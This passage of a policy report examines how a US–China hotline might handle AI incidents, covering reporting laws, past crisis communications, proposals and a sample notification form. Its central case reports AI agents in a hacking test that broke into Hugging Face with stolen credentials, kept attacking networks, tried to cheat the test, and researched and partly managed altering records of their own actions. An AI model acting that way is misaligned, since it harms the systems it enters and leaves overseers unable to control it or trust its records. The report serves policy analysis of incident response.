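The DTL normally requires 48 hours' notice, though either side can ask to waive this in a crisis. That looks very long compared with the attack, in which the agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had administrator-level control over parts of its systems by 12 July.

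### Reporting deadlines in American law

US law does little to support the first step in the chain, the company's report to a US agency. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the state laws set deadlines for reports to state offices. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it (statute as published by Counsel Stack), or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

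If both laws had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell New York and until 4 August to tell California. It told the public on 21 July. In the illustrative timeline, a notification reaches Beijing within 60 hours even through the slow chain. A US agency that relied on a report made at New York's deadline would start after those 60 hours had passed.

The laws might not have required a report. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and only if the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in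 met every condition. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a California emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

Later evidence made the deception condition easier to meet. Sixteen days after that hearing, METR reported that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The catastrophe condition is still harder to meet, since nobody was hurt and the known financial damage was limited.

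A threshold this high would keep most early warnings out of the system. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce the information needed to judge an incident, but these laws don't require a developer to report anything until much of that judgement has been made. They also note that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of models used internally. A state office could therefore hold useful information that never reached the federal officials running a channel to Beijing.

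### How it differs from a collision at sea

After the Hainan collision in 2001, Washington knew within the hour whose aircraft had collided and roughly where, because an American crew had radioed its own chain of command. In July 2026 the facts were inside a company, spread among teams that did not all understand their significance. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

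Unlike a navy crew, a company may also hesitate to report an incident for fear of an investigation or fines. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general announced an investigation after the break-in. Drawing on reporting systems in nine American industries, Wei and Heim (2025) warn in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that companies will not volunteer information to a regulator if they expect fines. Penalties may still be justified, but an agency that both punished developers and ran the channel would probably hear about fewer incidents.

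The published accounts also kept changing. OpenAI (2026) first announced that a "pre-release" model had taken part and that the models were looking for the test's solutions. A week later it described that model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face corrected the length it had given for the attack and its description of some datasets. An engineer trying to block the agents could have ignored these changes, but a Chinese official who had passed the first version to his superiors would have had to explain each one.

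METR acknowledges that a full investigation into why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The incident was also still under way when Hugging Face announced it. A collision lasts seconds, but the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. Anyone who told Beijing on 16 July that the danger had passed would have been wrong.

An AI accident can also look like an attack. The agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and they divided the work much as a team of human hackers would. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, how Americans would describe the same intrusion by a foreign state. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he answered, and he said he would expect an indictment or sanctions. Chinese officials could reasonably reach the same conclusion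 about an intrusion from the United States.

Washington would have had to say that an American company had told its most capable model to practise hacking, with safeguards off, and that the model had then chosen a real target by itself. This was true, but it would have sounded like an excuse. The best evidence for it was the agents' own messages and reasoning, which are full of attempts to cheat on the test. But OpenAI treated much of that material as commercially sensitive and limited METR to publishing thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

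A detailed warning can give away other secrets too. This one would have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to break into well-defended systems. It might also have described software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, which the recipient could use against others. Leaving out the flaws would have made the warning safer to send but less useful to the victim. OpenAI disclosed the stronger model's existence within a day of making the connection, so secrecy need not prevent a basic notification. But security officials clearing a message to Beijing might have been more cautious.

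### How the incident looked from China

In an account translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, China's Ministry of State Security described a model that "went rogue and escaped" during a test and attacked Hugging Face without any human instruction. The ministry thus publicly accepted that an American AI system had carried out a serious intrusion by accident. This was easy to accept because the victim was American and the story embarrassed an American company. It would have been harder to accept the same explanation for an intrusion into a Chinese network.

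Other state outlets emphasised that a Chinese model had helped Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the evidence because it resembled an attempt to hack (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026). It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". ChinaTalk, a newsletter that surveyed the Chinese reaction, concluded that Hugging Face used the model mostly to investigate after the attack, although a Hugging Face manager told CNBC that it had also helped contain the attack quickly. Either way, an engineer who receives a warning needs tools that will process the evidence attached to it.

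Chinese specialists were more interested in the security problem. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, was struck that an agent can fail thousands of times without tiring and needs to succeed only once. He wanted companies that disclose AI incidents to separate confirmed facts from speculation and claims that lack evidence. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, called for systems that automatically detect and isolate misbehaving agents. These systems would act before any government could send a message, and officials would then use the channel to explain what had happened.

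Xiao came closest to discussing a channel. She wrote on 3 September that governments that distrust each other may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and that one could retaliate for an accident. She proposed starting with designated emergency contacts at the relevant agencies.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, was more suspicious. In a 30 August essay mainly about Anthropic, it accused American companies of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue, and asked for a definition "that both sides can accept". The outlet is close to the leadership, so its essay suggests that Beijing might distrust a warning that relied on an American company's idea of what counts as dangerous. Beijing would have less to dispute in a message that listed compromised accounts.

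### A drone swarm in the South China Sea

If part of an American drone swarm malfunctioned in the South China Sea, as in Ruhl's example, the problem would be almost the reverse. The US military would have the first facts, because its operators would know how many drones had stopped responding, where they were last heading and whether they were armed. The contractor that wrote the software might have to explain the fault later, but nobody would need its engineers to establish that the drones were American.

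There would be much less time. For example, a surface drone moving at 20 knots could reach a Chinese ship ten nautical miles away in half an hour. If the drone's operators spent ten minutes trying to regain control and the nearest American ship then broadcast a warning by radio, the Chinese captain would have 20 minutes to move. If Washington requested a DTL call and Beijing took the full 24 hours to accept, the drone could travel 480 nautical miles before the call, fuel permitting.

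The first message could therefore be short. It would have to say that the craft were not under control, whether they carried weapons, which way they were heading and when they were expected to run out of fuel. The Chinese captain could check some of this by radar, but not whether anyone had ordered the approach. A Chinese engineer would have to search the network's records to check a report of a stolen credential.

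The American commander would also have a reason to hesitate. If he announced that a drone was out of control, a nearby Chinese ship would know it could probably pick the drone up, as one did with an American underwater drone in 2016. He might first spend another ten minutes trying to recover it, which in this example would halve the time the Chinese captain had to get out of the way.

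## Which features would make an AI channel work in a crisis

When contact between Washington and Beijing failed, the main obstacle was usually that a government chose not to talk, the official who answered needed permission to say anything, or nobody on the line had the facts. The table gives the main obstacle in each case, as far as the evidence shows it.

| Case | What was needed | What happened | Main obstacle |
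|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Jiang to hear Clinton's explanation | Jiang refused the call for days | Will |
| Hainan, first day, 2001 | News of the crew and help finding the Chinese pilot | The Foreign Ministry took no calls for 10 to 12 hours | Authority and knowledge |
| Hainan, later days | Access to the crew and agreed wording | Letters and meetings, but no completed call between presidents | Mostly will |
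| South China Sea, 2009 | An order to Chinese vessels to back off | The DTL rang unanswered; officials talked a day later | Unknown |
| Boyusec hacking, 2017 | Help in stopping the hackers | No meaningful response | Probably will |
| Wuhan outbreak, January 2020 | Early and accurate case details | Gao answered but had incomplete facts | Knowledge, then authority |
| War scare, October 2020 and January 2021 | Reassurance about American intentions | Both calls went through | None |
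| Proposed call, November 2020 | Further reassurance | The call did not take place | Unknown |
| Taiwan, 2022 | Contact to keep forces apart | Nobody answered | Will |
| Balloon, before the shoot-down, 2023 | Its purpose and likely course | Beijing replied late and slowly | Unclear |
| Balloon, after the shoot-down | A conversation between defence chiefs | Wei refused | Will |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The name of the responsible model | OpenAI took nine days to find out | Knowledge |

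On the first morning after the Hainan collision, Chinese officials had neither an agreed account nor permission to speak, so removing one obstacle would have left the other. In the balloon case, the obstacle changed within days. *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute, recounts that senior American diplomats got no answer to their early queries. Beijing then shared information slowly, evidently because it thought the balloon was a minor matter. The early silence and delay could have come from indifference, slow clearance or not knowing where the balloon was, but Wei's later refusal was deliberate.

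In five of the eleven failures, the main obstacle was a government's unwillingness to talk, and good procedures do little when a government has decided to stay silent. However, in all five cases one government was accusing the other of something. The first morning at Hainan, the Wuhan outbreak and the Hugging Face break-in went badly because people lacked facts or permission. An AI accident would probably begin in the same way, though governments might become unwilling to talk once somebody assigned blame.

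### The main proposals

Elmgren and Koh have the most detailed plan for the warning itself. They propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with three tiers that determine when and how officials use it. The tiers are based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The Forum is an industry body. The channel would carry only technical facts, and officials would trade intelligence, argue about responsibility and debate AI policy elsewhere.

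Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the MMCA. Its members would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents. Subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone. That determines who would handle the drone swarm, but it relies on the DTL, which has been slow and unreliable.

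Ruhl wants an AI incidents agreement based on two US–Soviet accords, the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. The 1971 agreement covered accidents involving nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version could use a new line or commit both sides to discussing AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl would also consider advance notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Both governments would find such notice much harder to give than an accident report, because it would reveal their plans to a competitor. He concedes that China may ignore the line, and treats this as a reason to build a shared habit of using hotlines.

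Walker and Wehsener, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, make the fullest case for using the channel regularly. They would combine regular use with maintenance and modern equipment, so that officials are not tempted to use commercial messaging apps instead. Kelly and colleagues, at the same institute, called for regular talks about AI before the first crisis.

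*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, focuses more on who takes part. It calls for regular exchanges between technical experts, with senior officials present, and suggests a possible commitment to make contact outside the schedule when something urgent happens. It considered agreed red lines too much to expect at this stage, and the September agreement contained none.

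Some analysts blame the disappointing Geneva talks of 2024 on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American side. It describes the Geneva channel as the work of generalists in diplomacy and the National Security Council, which it calls the main reason the channel did not survive the change of administration. Each description is partly right, because the two Americans in charge worked on technology policy but did not test models. The paper's larger argument is that neither government has an agency that can both evaluate an advanced model and act on the result, and that without one, presidents can create a channel but not a lasting process.

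*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the planned channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The channel has no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development, so both governments can easily accept it but can also easily ignore it.

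### Political insulation

Under a workable rule, each government would promise to keep receiving and acknowledging technical messages even while it suspended talks and visits. The promise would be in its own short text, separate from any trade deal.

The rule targets refusals like those over Taiwan and the balloon. Some evidence suggests it could work. Local hotlines on the China–India border still function between armies that have fought each other, and Beijing did not suspend trade talks in August 2022. But that same month it cut counter-narcotics work and the MMCA meetings, which were also narrow and practical.

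No agreement can force a leadership to stay in contact when it wants to show anger, and breaking a promise to do so could make its protest more forceful. The two governments can still make refusal less rewarding by giving it less publicity, since a refusal that few people hear about is a weak protest. When the Pentagon complains publicly about an unanswered call, it gives Beijing's protest a larger audience. American officials could instead log unanswered messages on the AI channel and raise them at the next technical meeting. Congress would dislike this, and an administration that hid a dangerous failure to respond would deserve some of the criticism that followed.

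Elmgren and Koh want formal recognition and provisions for renewal, partly to secure long-term investment. But each renewal date gives either side a chance to demand something. An agreement that runs until one side gives notice, as the 1998 maritime agreement does, would avoid this.

The channel also needs protection from American politics. In April 2026, according to the Asia Society, the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced models. He had been in the job for four days, and the objection was that he had worked for Anthropic. If he had been Beijing's designated contact, Beijing would have needed a new one that week. Career staff are a safer choice for that role.

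### Pre-delegated authority

Under this rule, a duty officer would have to acknowledge every message within 30 minutes, pass it to engineers and set a time for the next contact. The officer could also confirm a few agreed facts, such as whether a system's operators still controlled it, but would leave any statement about cause, blame or compensation to superiors.

This would remove the wait for clearance that took up much of the first day at Hainan and left the DTL's Chinese staff promising to check with their leaders. Gao might also have shared his suspicions sooner. It would not have helped after Belgrade, because Jiang himself refused the call.

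Beijing may not accept even this much. Dennis Wilder's Chinese contacts told him that their system does not allow "free play", and an officer who has permission to speak may still think it safer to wait. The rule should therefore require a fixed reply rather than permit one. An officer who is merely permitted to reply has to judge whether speaking is wise and take the blame if it was not, while an officer who is required to reply gets into trouble for staying silent. Ships' officers already answer the radio under standing rules of this sort, and nobody regards it as free play. The chances of Beijing agreeing seem fair for a bare acknowledgement and poor for anything more.

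Chinese leaders could still order the duty officer not to reply. But if a rule required replies within 30 minutes and staff always followed it, several hours of silence would suggest to Washington either a fault or an order from above. On the DTL, the same delay may mean only that the request is moving through offices.

American officers would need the same rule, with written authority from the White House to spare them the accusations General Milley faced.

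### Working-level technical contact

Each government would keep a list of specialists whom the duty officer could reach at any hour, including an engineer at each company that develops the most advanced models. Officials and specialists from the two countries would meet every three months to agree on terms and review incidents.

Contact between experts can supply missing knowledge. While talking to Gao about the Wuhan cases, Redfield spotted a flaw in how the Chinese agency was counting them. In July 2026, people who understood the evidence traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI by comparing their findings. But acquaintance has not made anyone in Beijing pick up the phone. Michael Green told The Christian Science Monitor that an arrangement from the later 1990s, meant to let the head of US Pacific Command "get through quickly and directly" to his Chinese equivalent, "didn't work."

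More basically, the governments may have little to tell each other. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, examines a popular model for the AI channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up these offices, which exchange arms-control notifications around the clock. Each government reports on weapons that it owns and understands. But private developers hold the facts about AI, and American rules only encourage them to share their models with the government. Al-Sayed concludes that copying the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

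Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think waiting for it to mature would take too long. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own models' work, which supports Al-Sayed's view of the biggest source of delay. But "pointless" is too strong, because American officials could have passed a Chinese victim's question to the likely companies without any new law.

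The specialists would have plenty to discuss without revealing secrets. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method that could be a starting point, which its staff presented at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. The method is for detecting early signs of loss of control, and is adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for crises. If both sides used the same list of signs, a duty officer could more easily decide whether a model's odd behaviour deserved a message.

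An AI channel should leave out the subject of access to models. The Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, while people in Washington can easily hear this as a demand for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. They would keep both model access and export controls off the agenda.

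### Routine use and drills

One side would send a test message each week at an unannounced hour, sometimes at night or on a holiday. Twice a year, staff from both countries would work through an invented incident together. These drills should expose problems before a real crisis, such as wrong contact details, forgotten procedures and gaps in the duty roster like the one on the weekend of the Hainan collision.

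Washington and Moscow test their hotline regularly. Walker and Wehsener also cite the lines the American and Russian militaries set up during the wars in Syria and Ukraine, which meant each side knew exactly how to contact the other after a serious incident. The Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, suggests that American and Chinese defence officials could hold joint crisis simulations.

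Successful tests of the US–China hotlines have proved little about whether the lines would work in a crisis. Chinese staff answered test calls on the DTL but made no progress on sensitive requests, and the cybercrime hotline was rehearsed but has no known emergency call. A year of perfect tests on an AI channel would show that the equipment worked and that someone was on duty, but not that leaders would let staff use the line when doing so was embarrassing. A better drill would require one side to report an invented failure by one of its own companies. If officials took two days to approve the message, planners would have found a delay that equipment tests can't reveal.

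A failed test can also cause alarm. In 1961 the link between the North American air defence command and the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers broke down by accident, and officers at the headquarters wondered whether they were under attack. If a test on the AI channel is missed, operators should therefore call on a second line before anyone draws conclusions. That line should use separate equipment, in case an AI agent has disabled the first one. Walker and Wehsener also recommend training more operators than the roster needs, so that one absence does not stop a message.

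### A fixed message format

Both governments would use the same form, with matching numbered fields in English and Chinese, and would separate confirmed facts from suspicions. They could answer "unknown" in any field. The form would cover questions as well as notifications, since the country harmed by an incident may notice it first.

A standard message format would spare interpreters from inventing vocabulary during an emergency and give officials less reason to speculate about causes. Ships in the western Pacific already use standard phrases, and the nuclear centres use short formatted messages. Al-Sayed expects that designing such a format could force governments to think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. But a format cannot correct wrong information or hostile intent, and Kosygin sent his 1967 threat in writing.

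The next serious incident may not fit the categories that officials choose today. Few people designing a form in 2025 would have included a field for hundreds of agents coordinating on an improvised message board. A free-text field and regular revisions to the form would help. For the basic fields, Elmgren and Koh point to existing work by the OECD, the AI Incident Database and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

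The format also needs a rule about when to send a message. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and the International Health Regulations, both of which tell governments when to warn others. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets reporting deadlines by severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines are too long for a first warning. A simpler trigger would be any incident that the operators have not contained and could reach the other country. It would cover a drifting drone swarm or a stolen model, but not a break-in the developer had already stopped.

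In this invented example, an AI agent under test has broken into a cloud service that hospitals in both countries use. The American notification might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Message | Notification 1, sent 04:10 UTC. Real event, not a test |
| 2. Event | An AI agent left its test environment and entered an outside cloud service |
| 3. Confirmed | It has used 14 stolen accounts, listed in the attachment. The first entry was at 22:35 UTC yesterday |
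| 4. Suspected | It may have reached hospital networks in China |
| 5. Unknown | Whether it has copied itself to other systems |
| 6. Control | The developer has stopped some copies of the agent. Others are still active |
| 7. Suggested action | Block the listed accounts and search login records for them |
| 8. Request | Acknowledge receipt |
| 9. Next message | By 06:10 UTC, even if nothing has changed |

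The form has no field for an apology or a cause. It also leaves out any assurance that no American agency directed the agent. Beijing would badly want that assurance, but a duty officer working around midnight in Washington could not be sure it was true. A senior official could send it once somebody had checked, and it would then be more credible.

The Chinese duty officer could send this reply without consulting anyone:

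> We received Notification 1 at 04:19 UTC and can read it. Technical staff have had it since 04:24 UTC. We are neither accepting nor disputing its contents in this reply. We will contact you again by 06:20 UTC.

The officer can send any of these sentences without knowing whether the notification is true. The reply leaves out whether the stolen accounts appeared in Chinese records, because disclosing this could reveal which networks Chinese investigators can monitor. Officials with more authority could decide whether to share it.

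### Whether a channel would help a liar

A government could use the channel to describe a deliberate attack as an accident, or to ask for patience while the attack continued. Walker and Wehsener report Tong Zhao's view that Beijing is reluctant to use hotlines partly because it fears adversaries will spread disinformation through them. Americans have reason to be suspicious too, since China Brief lists controlling narratives and influencing other states among the benefits that Beijing sees in military hotlines.

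The best protection against false messages is to send facts that the recipient can check. An engineer can search for 14 stolen accounts in minutes, and a sender who lists false ones will soon lose credibility. The agreement should also state that a recipient need not delay defensive measures after a notification. Beijing could then block the accounts, disconnect the hospitals and investigate the United States at the same time, so a false message would gain the sender little time.

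A sender could still deceive the recipient by listing ten compromised accounts and leaving out the four that mattered most, which would direct defenders to the wrong places. Engineers also can't check a claim about intent by reading login records. A recipient should therefore treat a notification as one piece of evidence and keep investigating. Impostors are another danger, since pranksters have reached several world leaders by posing as other leaders. Both sides can use the weekly tests to check that messages are authentic.

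Having no channel is also risky. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War, and did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously. War on the Rocks calls the results calamitous. Beijing could still have lied over a direct line, but American officials could have asked follow-up questions and compared the answers with what they saw on the ground.

### Whether Beijing would charge for keeping it open

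China has sought concessions before in return for joining such mechanisms, as Elmgren and Koh acknowledge. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, accused Beijing in Senate testimony of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure, according to Setopati, a Nepalese news site. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman linked a hotline to American deployments, saying Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while it builds up its forces in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

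Elmgren and Koh answer that neither side can use a channel as leverage if both believe they need it. They see signs of this belief in China, where the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". Their argument is sound but incomplete, because counter-narcotics cooperation stopped in 2022 despite a shared interest in it.

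An AI channel would work better in a crisis if losing it did Washington less harm. If Beijing threatened to close it, American officials could keep sending warnings to the same address, publish them, or ask the affected companies to contact each other. Third countries could also carry messages. Zhao writes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) that China often turns to intermediaries when it has no direct channel. Washington would still lose Chinese warnings and acknowledgements, so Beijing would keep some leverage, but probably not enough to justify a concession on chips or naval patrols.

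MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out such bargains from the start. Each side would share what it thought useful, whatever the other did. Washington would have to follow this rule too, which may be difficult while its trade negotiators also run the AI talks.

### Who should answer

Elmgren and Koh suggest, as one option among several, that the State Department lead on the American side with support from CAISI. Its counterpart would be China's foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that also oversees AI models.

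| Possible host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State Department with CAISI | Runs the American nuclear centre and can reach model testers | CAISI has no power to compel developers |
| US Treasury | Has direct access to both leaderships | Has little AI expertise and few staff for the work |
| American cyber and intelligence agencies | Understand intrusions and handle secret information | Have a narrower remit, and Beijing would distrust the spies among them |
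| Chinese foreign ministry with the CAC | Combines diplomats with the AI regulator | The ministry cannot direct other agencies |
| CAC alone | Is closer to engineers and to the top leadership | Companies may hesitate to report failures to their regulator |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Includes leading safety researchers | Is a network of institutions without government authority |

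The State Department's best qualification is that it already hosts the American end of the nuclear centre, so it knows how to staff a desk at night and send messages in an agreed format. CAISI would supply the expertise. It has arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, so its staff know whom to call. But these arrangements are voluntary, and the Asia Society thinks CAISI would be politically awkward as a formal diplomatic counterpart because it also publishes assessments of Chinese models. Having the State Department communicate with China while CAISI advises it would partly solve the political problem.

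Bessent could still get political backing for the channel and settle disputes about it while leaving the messages to others. His small staff could not judge at short notice whether a list of stolen accounts was serious.

The choice is harder in Beijing. The foreign ministry could offer Sun Xiaobo, a suitable official who heads its arms control department, coordinates its work on AI and has co-chaired a dialogue with Britain. He would suit technical talks better than the regional department that led the Chinese side in Geneva. But the Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Americans met a similar problem on Hainan, where the ministry promised them access to the crew but an officer turned them away.

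The CAC is the stronger candidate to receive warnings, mainly because it has a direct route to technical staff. The Asia Society expects information to reach the leadership quickly too, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the CAC. A fast route to Xi's office is useful if the leadership needs to act, but it could turn every warning into a political question. Engineers should therefore receive each message at the same time as the leadership, without waiting for its approval. The CAC already works with China's national computer emergency team, which seems a better place for a night desk than a policy department.

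Having the CAC receive warnings and the foreign ministry handle diplomatic follow-up looks better than relying on either alone. The CAC is both a state and a Party body, and Elmgren and Koh advise that it take part only as a state body.

None of these hosts commands a drone swarm. Elmgren and Koh note that the American nuclear centre has a State Department director and a serving senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, as deputy. They would copy this structure for AI, with a deputy from CAISI. If the duty desk also had a military officer, it could pass on a warning about a stray drone at once, even if the two governments had not agreed which channel should handle the incident.
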